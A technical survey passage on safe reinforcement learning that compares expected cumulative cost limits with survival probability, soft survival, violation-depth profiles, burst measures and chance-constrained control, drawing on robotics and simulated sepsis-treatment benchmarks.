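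When the limit is zero, the range shrinks to a single point. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, use this fact to replace the requirement that no violation ever happens with an expected cost limit of zero. They object to positive limits such as 25 when any violation is a catastrophe, because no amount of failure is then acceptable. They consider a positive limit appropriate for soft constraints such as wear or battery use. That distinction is reasonable, but it leaves out systems with a small, unavoidable risk of failure. No policy for such a system can meet a limit of zero, so the designer needs to state an acceptable failure probability instead.

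These inequalities count violation steps, so they apply to cumulative cost only if each violation costs 1. Some tasks use graded costs. In one task that Tomilin and colleagues built, a humanoid has to walk under a low ceiling, and its cost is proportional to how far it rises above the permitted height. A humanoid that rises slightly above that height in every episode would have an average cost close to 0 and a survival probability of 0. If every violation costs at least $b$, the failing-episode rate is at most the average cost divided by $b$. Without such a minimum, a low average cost doesn't limit the failing-episode rate unless it is exactly zero.

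### Bursts and other clues

Violations are likely to come in bursts in practice, because a robot that drives into a hazard needs time to drive out again. Eckel and colleagues compare two paths through a forbidden zone that have similar cumulative costs. The longest unbroken run of violation steps is 8 on one path and 3 on the other. They propose a measure based on the longest run in each episode, divided by the episode's length. They consider long runs worse because a prolonged violation can do more harm than a few brief ones.

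When the per-step violation rate is fixed, longer runs of violations are associated with higher survival probability. If each mistake accounts for more violation steps, there must be fewer mistakes, so more episodes can be free of them. A policy that violates the constraint in bursts of 50 steps fails less often than one with the same number of isolated violations, but its failures last longer. Both paths in the illustration count as failures, so the run length in a single episode is not enough to determine how often the policy fails.

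Calculating survival from the expected number of violation steps per episode, $\mathbb{E}[N]$, also requires the average number of violation steps in a failing episode, $m$. Survival is then $1 - \mathbb{E}[N]/m$. Few researchers report $m$, but *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* defines a similar measure. Besides the violation rate, which is the share of episodes over the threshold, it defines a "violation magnitude", the average excess in those episodes. With unit costs and a threshold of zero, the magnitude would be $m$ and the violation rate would be the failing-episode rate.

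The spread of costs across episodes also helps. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability that a quantity lies far from its average on one side, to limit the chance of a very high cost. Applied to very low costs instead, the same inequality gives

$$S \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}[N]^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the number of violation steps per episode. If a policy averages 25 violation steps with a standard deviation of 10, its survival probability is at most 0.14, because costs that stay close to 25 leave little room for episodes with no violations. With a standard deviation of 50 the ceiling rises to 0.80. A large spread permits high survival without guaranteeing it, since a policy with a standard deviation of 50 could still have at least one violation in every episode.

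The formula requires the spread across episodes of a single policy, but published error bars often show a different spread. Tomilin and colleagues, for instance, report confidence intervals across ten training runs. All ten runs could produce policies with an average cost near 25 while the episodes of each policy range from 0 to several hundred.

### When expected cost is the probability of failure

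Expected cumulative cost equals the rate of failing episodes if a violation has a cost of 1, the episode ends at the first violation, and there is no discounting. These are the conditions behind Geibel and Wysotzki's risk measure. A cost limit of 0.05 then requires a survival probability of at least 0.95, and an ordinary CMDP algorithm can enforce this limit. The usual limit of 25 would have no effect, since no episode could have a cost above 1.

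The equality can hold even if the simulation continues after a failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) models failure with two states. An agent that leaves the safe set, such as a two-legged robot that falls over, passes through a marker state with a cost of 1 and then enters an absorbing state with a cost of 0. It therefore incurs the cost of failure exactly once, however long the episode continues.

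If the agent instead incurred a cost of 1 at every step after a failure, the equality would no longer hold. In a 1,000-step episode, a fall at step 100 would give a total cost of about 900 and a fall at step 900 about 100, so the average cost would depend on when the robot falls as well as how often.

Ending episodes at the first violation also makes a per-step violation rate more informative. Suppose again that the rate is 0.1%, now computed by dividing all violation steps by all the steps the robot took. Failing episodes are shorter than successful ones, and each contributes only one violation. If episodes last up to 1,000 steps, survival can then be at most about 0.5. It reaches that figure when half of the episodes fail at the first step and the rest run for the full 1,000 steps, which gives roughly one violation per 1,000 steps taken. If the robot stays in the simulation after a violation,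 the same rate allows survival of up to 0.999.

If the hazard is constant and episodes end at the first violation, the violation rate per step taken estimates the hazard. With a hazard of 0.001 and a planned length of 1,000 steps, about 63% of episodes fail and the average episode lasts 632 steps, which gives one violation per 1,000 steps taken, or 0.1%. Dividing the failures by the planned 1,000 steps per episode would instead give 0.063%, which underestimates the hazard because failures cut episodes short.

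Discounting breaks the equality even if each failure counts only once. Wagener and colleagues show that limiting the discounted cost to $\delta$ is equivalent to requiring a discounted survival of at least $1-\delta$, which late failures hardly affect. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure at step 300 adds only 0.049 to the discounted cost, so a policy that fails then in every episode still satisfies a limit of 0.05. Reading that limit as a 5% chance of failure per episode would understate the policy's failure rate by a factor of 20.

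### A violation rate that guarantees survival

In tasks where the robot can violate the constraint repeatedly, a low enough violation rate still guarantees a given level of survival. Chen and colleagues state the condition for an episode with states at times 0 to $T$, which makes $T+1$ states in total. If the expected share of unsafe states satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{N}{T+1}\right] \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{T+1},$$

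then the survival probability is at least $1-\delta$.

The proof uses Boole's inequality, also known as the union bound. As *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) states, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no greater than the sum of their individual probabilities. Here each event is a violation at one time step, and the sum of their probabilities is $\mathbb{E}[N]$, which the condition keeps at or below $\delta$.

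For 95% survival over 1,000 steps, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the permitted share of unsafe steps is $0.05/1000$, or 0.005%. This is an average of one unsafe step every 20 episodes. It is equivalent to a cost limit of 0.05, which is 1/500 of the usual limit of 25.

A policy can also meet the survival target without meeting the condition. Suppose it fails in 4% of episodes and spends 50 steps in a hazard each time. Its survival probability is 0.96, above the target of 0.95, but it averages 2 violation steps per episode, 40 times the permitted number. Boole's inequality adds up the violation probabilities of all steps, so each failed episode counts 50 times. With bursts of this length, the policy could fail in at most 0.1% of episodes and still meet the condition, so an agent trained under it would have to reach a survival probability of 0.999 when the designer asked for 0.95.

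This safety margin depends mainly on how much violations cluster. If each of the 1,000 steps has an independent 0.005% chance of a violation, the survival probability is 0.951, almost exactly the target. When violations are rare and independent, few episodes contain more than one, so the sum in Boole's inequality counts few episodes more than once.

Schmid and colleagues showed the effect of the extra caution in a control problem with 20 time steps by comparing a policy based on Boole's inequality with one that treated the survival probability exactly. Both policies had a survival probability of 0.9, but the exact one performed better on the task. Chen and colleagues also derived a bound on how much return an agent can lose by training under the stricter condition.

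Control engineers instead use Boole's inequality to give each constraint its own share of the permitted failure probability, with the shares adding up to no more than the total. The shares can differ. If a robot has to pass through a narrow gap at step 400, the designer can assign most of the permitted 5% to that step. Chen and colleagues' condition restricts only the total, so it leaves this division to the learning algorithm.

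By the left-hand inequality from earlier, a policy with a per-step violation rate above 5% can't meet the target survival probability of 95%. Between the two thresholds, the rate alone doesn't determine whether the policy meets the target. For episodes of 1,000 steps, the thresholds are as follows.

| Target survival | Average violation steps that guarantee it | Average violation steps that rule it out |
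|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.1 or fewer | more than 100 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 or fewer | more than 50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 or fewer | more than 10 |

The thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, which is the length of the episode. A policy with an average cost of 25 may or may not meet a survival target of 0.90 or 0.95, but it certainly misses 0.99.

### The correction for discounted costs

Chen and colleagues' guarantee applies to undiscounted costs, but many reinforcement learning algorithms use discounted ones. Mestres and colleagues prove a version that covers both. The agent incurs a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ in an unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ in a safe one, and its expected discounted total cost must not exceed zero. Each step adds a small allowance for violations, and each violation uses some of it. Without discounting, this condition is the same as Chen and colleagues'.

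With discounting, the condition guarantees only that survival is at least $1 - \delta\,\kappa(\gamma)$, where

$$\kappa(\gamma) = \frac{1 + \gamma^{-1} + \gamma^{-2} + \dots + \gamma^{-T}}{T+1}.$$

The factor $\kappa$ is 1 without discounting and grows as $\gamma$ falls. For 1,000 steps and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives these values:

| $\gamma$ | $\kappa(\gamma)$ | Guaranteed survival |
|---|---|---|
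| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.9999 | 1.05 | 0.947 |
| 0.999 | 1.72 | 0.914 |
| 0.99 | about 2,290 | none |

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the guarantee disappears, because discounting gives late violations very little weight. The total discounted allowance over the episode is about 0.005, and a violation at the last step counts as only $0.99^{999}$, or about 0.00004. A robot that drove into a hazard at the last step of every episode would use less than 1% of its allowance and have a survival probability of 0.

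The proof corrects for this by assuming the worst case. It starts from the union bound on undiscounted violations, then uses the fact that every violation has a discount weight of at least $\gamma^T$, the weight of the last step. Dividing the discounted total by $\gamma^T$ therefore gives an upper bound on the undiscounted total, no matter when the violations happen.

Mestres and colleagues also show how to restore the full guarantee by replacing the per-step allowance of $\delta/(T+1)$ with $\delta/((T+1)\kappa(\gamma))$. At $\gamma = 0.999$ this lowers the allowance only from 0.005% to about 0.003%, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ it lowers it to about two millionths of a percent. With this smaller allowance, a policy that violates the constraint only at the last step can do so in 5% of episodes, as intended, but a policy that violates it only at the first step can do so in only about two episodes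 per million.

In their experiments, Mestres and colleagues used a discount factor below 1 because it worked better, and a smoothed version of the cost that encourages the robot to keep its distance from the boundary of the safe set. The smoothed cost is never lower than the original, so the same bound applies. They report that the theoretical guarantee was loose compared with the safety their robots achieved.

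## When cumulative cost and survival rank policies differently

Policy A violates the constraint at exactly one step in every episode. Policy B violates it at 100 steps in 2% of episodes and never in the rest. A's average cumulative cost is 1 and B's is 2, so A is safer by that measure. But B is safer by survival probability, which is 0.98 for B and 0 for A.

Both pairs of figures are exact, so more test episodes would not remove the disagreement. Mean cost counts every violation step in an episode equally, while survival is unaffected by any step after the first violation. Other safety measures also involve a trade-off between frequent small failures and rare large ones, and they don't all rank the same policy first.

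| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Safer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cumulative cost | 1 | 2 | A |
| Survival probability | 0 | 0.98 | B |
| Probability of a cost above 25 | 0 | 0.02 | A |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes | 1 | 20 | A |
| Soft survival, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.990 | 0.987 | A |
| Soft survival, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 0.951 | 0.980 | B |

The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes is a form of conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses it to find policies whose average cost hides very bad episodes. On the eight-hazard *Goal* task, CPO had a lower average cost than TRPO-Lagrangian (19 versus 47) but a higher average cost in its worst 10% of episodes (139 versus 110).

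Those episodes accounted for about 73% of CPO's violation steps, against 23% of TRPO-Lagrangian's. CPO's violations were more concentrated, like B's, so more of its episodes could have been free of violations, which would give it the higher survival probability despite its worse tail. These averages don't determine whether it did.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a similar conflict. It compares agents that adapt to a new task from a record of recent experience, without further training, while keeping within a cost budget. On a simulated running task, the method A-Lag exceeded its budget in 15.8% of episodes and Safe AD in 12.3%. But A-Lag went over by about 13 each time and Safe AD by about 20, and A-Lag had the lower mean cost. These figures measure budget overruns, so an episode with a few violations could still count as safe, but the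 choice between frequent small failures and rarer large ones is the same.

### How soft survival changes sides

Under soft survival, in which each violation ends the modelled process only with some probability, either policy can rank higher. An episode with $G$ violation steps of size 1 survives with probability $e^{-\lambda G}$. Without discounting, soft survival over a whole episode is therefore $e^{-\lambda}$ for A and $0.98 + 0.02\,e^{-100\lambda}$ for B.

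When $\lambda$ is very small, $e^{-\lambda G}$ is close to $1 - \lambda G$, so soft survival is close to one minus $\lambda$ times the mean cost. At $\lambda = 0.001$, soft survival is about 0.999 for A and 0.998 for B, the same ranking as mean cost. When $\lambda$ is large, almost any violation brings an episode's survival close to 0, so soft survival approaches strict survival.

The ranking by survival probability depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.01$, an episode with 100 violation steps loses 0.632 of its survival probability, about 64 times the loss from a single step. At $\lambda = 0.05$ it loses 0.993, only about 20 times the single-step loss, because the probability can't fall below 0. A fails 50 times as often as B, so B ranks higher when the ratio of these losses is below 50, which happens once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.016.

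Choosing $\lambda$ therefore means deciding how much worse a long violation is than a short one. B scores far higher than A at both values that Milosevic, Franz and colleagues used in their experiments, 0.2 for walking and 0.9 for Safety-Gymnasium. At 0.2, A's soft survival is 0.82 and B's is still 0.98.

### The violation-depth profile

In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues introduce a curve that contains both measures. Let $G_t$ be the total size of all violations up to and including step $t$. The violation-depth profile of a policy is

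$$\Omega_\pi(b) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\{G_t \ge b\}\right],$$

where the indicator is 1 if the total has reached the depth $b$ and 0 otherwise. The profile measures how much discounted time an episode spends after its violations have added up to $b$. Multiplied by $1-\gamma$, it becomes a probability, namely the chance that the total has reached $b$ by the random stopping time $T_\gamma$ that the discount factor defines:

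$$(1-\gamma)\,\Omega_\pi(b) = \Pr_\pi(G_{T_\gamma} \ge b).$$

The curve is easiest to picture without discounting, as the chance that an episode's total reaches $b$ by the end. For A, this chance is 1 up to a depth of 1 and 0 beyond it. For B, it is 0.02 up to a depth of 100 and 0 beyond it. A's profile is a tall, narrow block with an area of 1, and B's is a low, wide block with an area of 2. These areas are the two mean costs. With discounting, the expected discounted cost $J_c$ is likewise the area under the profile:

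$$J_c(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\int_0^\infty \Omega_\pi(b)\,db.$$

Soft survival depends on a weighted area, in which greater depths count for less:

$$\bar S_\pi(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[e^{-\lambda G_{T_\gamma}}\bigr] = 1 - \lambda(1-\gamma)\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda b}\,\Omega_\pi(b)\,db.$$

The integral is the Laplace transform of the profile, which multiplies the profile at each depth $b$ by $e^{-\lambda b}$ and adds up the results. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the far end of B's block, at a depth of 100, has a weight of 0.37. At $\lambda = 0.05$, its weight is 0.007, so most of B's width adds little to the integral and A's height determines the ranking.

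Strict survival depends only on the height of the curve just above zero, which is 1 for A and 0.02 for B. The height just above 25, the usual cost limit, is the limit-exceedance probability. Readers could calculate all of these measures if a paper published the whole curve. Soft survival at every value of $\lambda$ would give the same information, but very different curves can have the same soft survival at any one value.

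### When one measure fixes the other

In one special case, a single soft survival figure does determine the cost. Milosevic and colleagues call a profile single-scale if it falls exponentially from its highest possible starting point:

$$\Pr_\pi(G_{T_\gamma} \ge b) = e^{-b/\tau}.$$

The whole curve is then described by one number, $\tau$. The area under the curve is $\tau$, so the expected discounted cost is $\tau$ and soft survival is $1/(1+\lambda\tau)$. A cost limit of $d$ is therefore equivalent to requiring a soft survival of at least $1/(1+\lambda d)$. With a discounted cost limit of 2.5 and $\lambda = 0.9$, soft survival must be at least 0.31.

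In the exact single-scale case, the curve starts at a height of 1, which means that practically every episode has some violation, however small, by the random stopping time. Cost and soft survival therefore match perfectly only for policies whose strict survival at that time is 0.

A two-state example from the same paper shows how badly the match can fail. In the initial state, the agent chooses between a safe action with no cost and a risky action with a cost of $M$. Both lead to a second state, where the agent stays forever at no further cost. If the agent takes the risky action with probability $q$, then

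$$\bar S = 1 - q\,(1-e^{-\lambda M}), \qquad J_c = qM.$$

Suppose $\lambda = 0.05$ and soft survival has to stay at 0.98. With $M = 100$, the agent can take the risky action about 2% of the time, for an expected cost of about 2. With $M = 10{,}000$, it can still take the action about 2% of the time, because an episode's survival probability can't fall below zero, but the expected cost is now about 200. Raising $M$ further increases the expected cost without limit while soft survival stays the same.

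This requires violations of unlimited size. In an episode of 1,000 steps with costs of 0 or 1, the total cost can't exceed 1,000. Even then, an undiscounted soft survival of 0.98 at $\lambda = 0.05$ is compatible with a mean total cost from about 0.4 to 20, a fiftyfold range.

A low mean cost guarantees a high soft survival because, by Jensen's inequality, soft survival is at least $e^{-\lambda J_c}$. Policy A has the lowest soft survival possible for its mean cost because it spreads its violations evenly over all episodes. The guarantee weakens as $\lambda$ grows, and for very large $\lambda$ it gives almost no information about strict survival.

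### A test on eight tasks

Milosevic and colleagues tested how closely real profiles match the single-scale form on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. For each task, they trained a policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that ignores costs, and fitted an exponential curve to its profile. To match the form, the profile must fall exponentially, and the fitted curve must start at 1 when expressed as a probability.

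The exponential shape fitted well on most tasks, but the starting height varied widely. The table below gives the starting height as a probability, along with the fitted scale $\tau$ and the measured discounted cost, which should be equal in the single-scale case.

| Task | Starting height (should be 1) | Fitted $\tau$ | Discounted cost | Verdict in the results table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.81 | 96.5 | 80.1 | match |
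| Ant | 0.77 | 51.6 | 38.4 | match |
| Hopper | 0.63 | 72.4 | 36.7 | match |
| CarButton | 0.21 | 37.7 | 10.6 | mismatch |
| PointGoal | 0.04 | 39.7 | 4.2 | mismatch |
| PointPush | 0.03 | 89.9 | 4.8 | mismatch |
| RacecarCircle | 0.005 | 94.8 | 1.4 | mismatch |
| Humanoid | 0.003 | 2.9 | 0.0 | mismatch |

The paper's results table marks Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, as a match, while the text and a figure caption call it a mismatch. Milosevic and colleagues give no cut-off for an approximate match, but the mismatch reading is more convincing because Hopper's $\tau$ is about twice its measured cost. They consider the test inconclusive for Humanoid, PointGoal and PointPush, since the policies had violations in only 18%, 13% and 11% of episodes.

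Even the two clear matches are less useful than they look when $\lambda$ is large. If Ant's fitted curve is accurate and every violation has size 1, soft survival at $\lambda = 0.9$ is about 0.25. The single-scale formula would convert this into a discounted cost of about 3, but the measured cost was 38.4. At $\lambda = 0.005$, the same calculation gives about 37. Soft survival depends on the whole area under the curve when $\lambda$ is small, but mostly on the curve's starting height when $\lambda$ is large, so a starting height of 0.77 instead of 1 then produces a large error.

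The profile also varies with the policy, even on the same task. Training with a constraint changes how often and how long an agent violates it, so a profile from an unconstrained policy may be a poor guide to the final one. Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a mismatch doesn't mean an agent trained for survival will exceed the cost limit. In their results, at least one of their two survival-based algorithms met the cost limit on six of the eight tasks, including three of the five that the table marks as mismatches. The test shows only whether one can calculate cost from soft survival, not whether training for survival keeps cost low.

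### Which harms fit which measure

Whether A or B is safer depends on what a violation does. Mean cost suits harms that add up, where each violation step does the same damage. Milosevic and colleagues give fuel and total exposure as examples. If each violation step exposes a robot's electronics to one unit of radiation, 100 episodes with policy A add about 100 units and 100 episodes with policy B about 200. A is the better policy, however the exposure is divided among the episodes.

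Mean cost is less suitable if each episode has its own supply. If a drone has enough battery for 25 units of extra flying per flight, units left unused on one flight can't be used on the next. The limit-exceedance probability, here the chance of using more than 25 units in one flight, is then a better measure than mean cost or survival.

A survival rule that depends only on the current state and action can't enforce such a budget. Milosevic and colleagues prove this with an example in which an agent can reach the same state by a route that costs 0 or one that costs 1. A risky action in that state costs 1, and the total budget is 1. The agent can take the action without exceeding the budget only if it took the zero-cost route, but the rule has to treat both cases alike because the state doesn't include past cost. Adding the remaining budget to the state would solve the problem.

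Crash damage doesn't add up in this way, because the steps a drone spends lying on the ground afterwards add little to it. If a violation means a crash, A crashes in every episode and B in one out of 50. B is clearly safer, even though A has the lower mean cost.

A brief loss of comfort is different because it can end without lasting damage. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker mention a heating system that must save energy while keeping a room comfortable. Suppose an episode is one day, divided into five-minute steps. Policy A leaves the room too cold for five minutes every day, and policy B leaves it too cold for more than eight hours on one day in 50. Most people would probably prefer A, yet its survival probability is 0. Mean cost also ranks A as better, as does soft survival with a small $\lambda$.

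Milosevic and colleagues argue that the limits in their walking experiments should be measured by survival, because a foot that strikes the ground too hard is a sign that the gait is getting worse, and gentle steps elsewhere don't make up for it. Under a cost limit, an agent can offset violations in one part of an episode with restraint in another. Their argument is a good reason to avoid this, but how heavily a slightly hard step should count still depends on $\lambda$.

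*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tests for several kinds of harm by robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. When a robot used too much force, the longest unbroken violation in an episode typically lasted one to four control steps, or at most a fifth of a second. When it pushed a nearby object more than 5 mm out of place, the object typically stayed displaced for 42 to 47 steps, a little over two seconds. The paper concludes that severity is more informative than duration for force, whereas displacement and tilt build up over time.

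Counting violation steps can still mislead when a robot displaces an object. A robot that knocks a cup aside early in an episode collects more violation steps than one that does so near the end, although the mistake is the same. If the displacement itself is the harm, a single cost for each displaced object would be fairer. Counting steps works better when the damage continues, such as when a robot holds a full cup at an angle and it keeps spilling. A designer can also combine measures by setting a survival requirement for collisions and a cost limit for wear.

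### Severity

Strict survival treats a robot that clips the edge of a hazard and one that drives through the middle as equal failures. To partly address this, designers could report one survival probability that counts any contact with a hazard as a violation and another that counts only contact above a damaging speed. This works if there are one or two meaningful thresholds, but less well if harm increases gradually.

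Soft survival takes the size of violations into account, but policies with similar soft survival can still differ in the severity of their violations. Milosevic and colleagues trained their 22-muscle walker either for its normal task or for soft survival alone. Soft survival was 0.691 with task training and 0.683 with survival training, a difference within the variation between training runs. The average violation per step was over a third larger with survival training, at 0.111 compared with 0.082. Discounting may explain part of this, because late violations hardly affect their survival measure. The exponential formula also gives less weight to further violations in an episode that already has many.

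Severity measures have the opposite weakness. The average excess in failing episodes, which *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* calls the violation magnitude, doesn't show how many episodes fail. A policy that fails badly in a few episodes could improve its score by also failing slightly in many others, which would lower the average.

### Duration

Eckel and colleagues call their measure of long violation runs the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). In each batch of training episodes, they find the episode whose longest run takes up the largest share of its length, and they average these shares over many batches. In their experiments, they average only the worst 10% of batches. They calculate EMCC separately for each third of training to track how it changes.

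Survival probability can reverse a ranking of policies based on cumulative cost. One experiment compared a Lagrangian version of SAC with WCSAC, which constrains the upper tail of the cost distribution, in a Safety-Gymnasium task where a robot has to move in a circle without leaving a safe area. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Algorithm | Share of training steps in violation | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third |
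|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 33% | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| WCSAC | 18% | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

SAC-Lagrangian spent almost twice as much of its training in violation as WCSAC, but in shorter stretches. In the last third of training, the longest violations in WCSAC's worst batches took up 64% of an episode. Which algorithm is safer depends on how violations cause harm. Shorter stretches would help a vehicle that overheats after a long time in a hot area, but might not help one that is damaged each time it crosses a boundary.

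Eckel and colleagues also contrast SAC-Lagrangian with TRPO-Lagrangian, which had a lower violation rate but a higher EMCC on the same task. This comparison is less reliable because the batches contained 20 episodes for TRPO-Lagrangian and only one for SAC-Lagrangian. The highest value among 20 episodes tends to be larger than the value from one, even if the policies are equally safe.

Policy B's EMCC score can depend heavily on the number of episodes per batch. This example assumes that B's episodes last 1,000 steps and that its 100 violation steps are consecutive. With one episode per batch, only 2% of batches contain a failure, so the worst 10% of batches average 0.02. With 20 episodes per batch, about a third of batches contain a failure, and the worst 10% average 0.1, five times as high. Policy A scores 0.001 either way, so EMCC ranks it as safer than B even though A violates the constraint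 in every episode.

### Recovery

An episode with any violation counts as a failure under survival, even if the policy recovers afterward. This is a particular problem when an episode begins outside the safe set, because survival is then 0 whatever the policy does.

Medical treatment provides a clear case. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, used hospital records to build simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A policy chooses treatments such as fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure over 96 hours. Its effectiveness depends on the SOFA score, which rates organ failure and should be low. For safety, the level of lactate in the blood should stay below 4 mmol/L, and the benchmark has four measures:

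- the share of time with lactate below the threshold
- the total time at or above it
- the highest lactate level
- the excess area, which multiplies how far lactate is above the threshold by how long it stays there.

For a patient who arrives with high lactate, the total time and the excess area show how quickly treatment lowers it. Wang and colleagues report that a few such patients account for most of the variation in excess area, while most patients never cross the threshold. One could calculate the strict survival probability, the share of patients who stay safe throughout, from each patient's highest lactate level, but it is not one of the four measures.

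The policies ranked differently on effectiveness and safety across 70 test patients. A version of SAC trained separately for each patient and free to choose when to treat had the best average SOFA score, 5.39, but lactate was too high for an average of 9.3 hours. A PPO-Lagrangian policy with fixed treatment times, also trained separately for each patient, had a slightly worse score of 5.74 but only 2.2 hours of high lactate.

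The safety measures also ranked two PPO policies differently. The policy trained on groups of similar patients had less time above the threshold than the one trained on the whole patient population (8.2 hours against 10.0), but its average excess area was larger (27.2 against 16.2). The spread across patients was several times larger than these averages, so the figures don't establish which policy is safer. They do illustrate that a policy can reduce the time spent in violation while making the remaining violations more severe.

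The paper *CSPO* measures recovery during training by "time to safety", the number of training epochs an algorithm needs to bring its average cost back under the limit. An algorithm with a short time to safety may still produce a policy that is slow to leave a hazard.

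## How a survival constraint changes behaviour

A survival constraint asks for the policy with the highest return among those that survive often enough. Control engineers more often minimise an operating cost, such as fuel or battery charge, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. Operating cost is separate from the costs that a CMDP charges for violations. If $\ell$ is the operating cost of a step and $\alpha$ is the required survival probability, the problem is

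$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad S(T)\ge\alpha.$$

An optimal policy for this problem may drive into a hazard on purpose because of how the constraint treats an episode that has already failed.

### A memory of past violations

Suppose a robot has to get past two hazards in a row. At each one, it can drive straight through, which uses 1 unit of battery and always causes a violation, or go around, which uses 3 units and has a 5% chance of causing a violation. The better choice at the second hazard depends on what happened at the first. If the robot has had no violation yet, going around gives it a 95% chance of finishing the episode without one. If it has already had a violation, the episode is a failure whatever it does next, so it may as well drive straight through and save 2 units of battery.

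The robot's position and speed are the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on the current state can't tell them apart. This is a problem for dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and needs the value of a state not to depend on how the robot got there. In their 2023 paper, Schmid and colleagues solve it by adding a yes-or-no memory to the state:

$$b_0=\mathbb{1}_{\mathcal C}(s_0),\qquad b_{t+1}=\mathbb{1}_{\mathcal C}(s_{t+1})\,b_t.$$

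The memory $b$ starts at 1 and drops to 0 for good at the first violation. Its average value at the end of the episode is therefore the survival probability. If the robot earns a reward of $\lambda$ for finishing with $b=1$, dynamic programming works again:

$$J_T(s,b)=-\lambda b,\qquad J_t(s,b)=\min_a\bigl\{\ell(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[J_{t+1}(s',b')]\bigr\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, not the soft-survival parameter. With $\lambda=10$ and no violation so far, going around the second hazard has a value of $3-0.95\times10=-6.5$, and driving through has a value of 1. The robot goes around because lower values are better. After a violation, the values are 3 and 1, so it drives through. At the first hazard, going around has a value of $3+0.95\times(-6.5)+0.05\times1=-3.125$ and driving through has a value of 2, so the robot goes around. The resulting policy survives with probability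 $0.95^2$, or about 0.90, and uses 5.9 units on average. A robot that always went around would survive equally often but use 6 units.

Other requirements need a different memory. A delivery succeeds only if the robot reaches its target without a violation on the way. For such tasks, *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) uses a variable with three values: failed, under way and delivered. For a cost budget, the memory is the remaining budget. The method in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* rounds the starting budget down and each cost up, so that rounding can't make a policy look safer than it is.

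### The price of survival

The robot could also drive through both hazards, which uses 2 units of battery, but it would never survive. If the required survival probability is 0.6, this reckless policy fails the requirement, while the careful policy exceeds it but uses a lot of battery. To meet the requirement with the least battery use on average, the robot chooses between the two policies at random at the start of each episode, picking the careful one with a probability of about 0.66. Its survival probability is then exactly 0.6, and its average battery use is 4.6 units, compared with 5.9 for the careful policy alone.

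Schmid and colleagues proved that an optimal policy never needs to mix more than two deterministic policies. On a graph of operating cost against survival probability, each deterministic policy is a point, and mixing two policies can produce any point on the line between them. The best mixtures form the lower edge of the region these lines fill, and every point on that edge is either a single policy or a mixture of two.

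The multiplier $\lambda$ is the slope of this edge, which is the extra operating cost per unit of survival probability gained. In the example, the careful policy uses 3.9 more units of battery than the reckless one and raises the survival probability by 0.9025, so the slope is about 4.3. The careful policy is optimal if $\lambda$ is above this value, and the reckless one is optimal if it is below. At exactly this value they are equally good, which is why an optimal policy can mix them. Raising $\lambda$ never lowers the survival probability, so the algorithm can find the right value by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

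In the 2024 paper, Schmid and colleagues computed such mixtures for a simulated vehicle with 15 steps to complete its task. In the first task, the vehicle had to reach a target with a probability of 60%. The optimal solution mixed a policy that succeeded 51.7% of the time at a cost of 10.45 with one that succeeded 64.0% of the time at a cost of 13.57. It chose the safer policy about two-thirds of the time, for an average cost of 12.55. In a second task, the vehicle had to stay inside a safe set with a probability of 90%. A single policy achieved this exactly, so no mixture was needed.

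The second task also shows how steeply the required drive effort can rise with survival probability. With no drive effort, the vehicle survived 58.7% of the time. Reaching 90% survival took a drive effort of 3.63, and reaching the highest achievable survival, 94.7%, took 11.87. Each percentage point above 90% therefore took about 15 times as much additional effort, on average, as each point between 58.7% and 90%. These figures come from a coarse grid of positions and actions. In simulations without the grid, the 90% policy survived only 86.4% of the time, slightly short of its constraint.

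### Failing on purpose

Under the mixture for the two hazards, the robot drives through both without trying to avoid them in about a third of episodes. The constraint allows 40% of episodes to fail, but careful driving would fail in only about 10%. Driving through the hazards saves battery, so the optimal policy does it as often as the constraint allows.

The main objection to the standard survival constraint is that it only caps the number of failed episodes. It gives the policy no incentive to limit the damage within a failed episode, or to avoid failures that lose little reward and stay within the cap.

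The first of these effects explains why the optimal policy beat the one based on Boole's inequality in the 20-step control problem from the 2023 paper by Schmid and colleagues. A vehicle had to avoid a restricted area, and its operating cost depended on its distance from a central point. Under the optimal policy, a vehicle that had entered the area kept driving through it, for an average cost of 7,260. The policy based on Boole's inequality penalises each step spent in the area, so the vehicle left as quickly as possible, at an average cost of 7,580.

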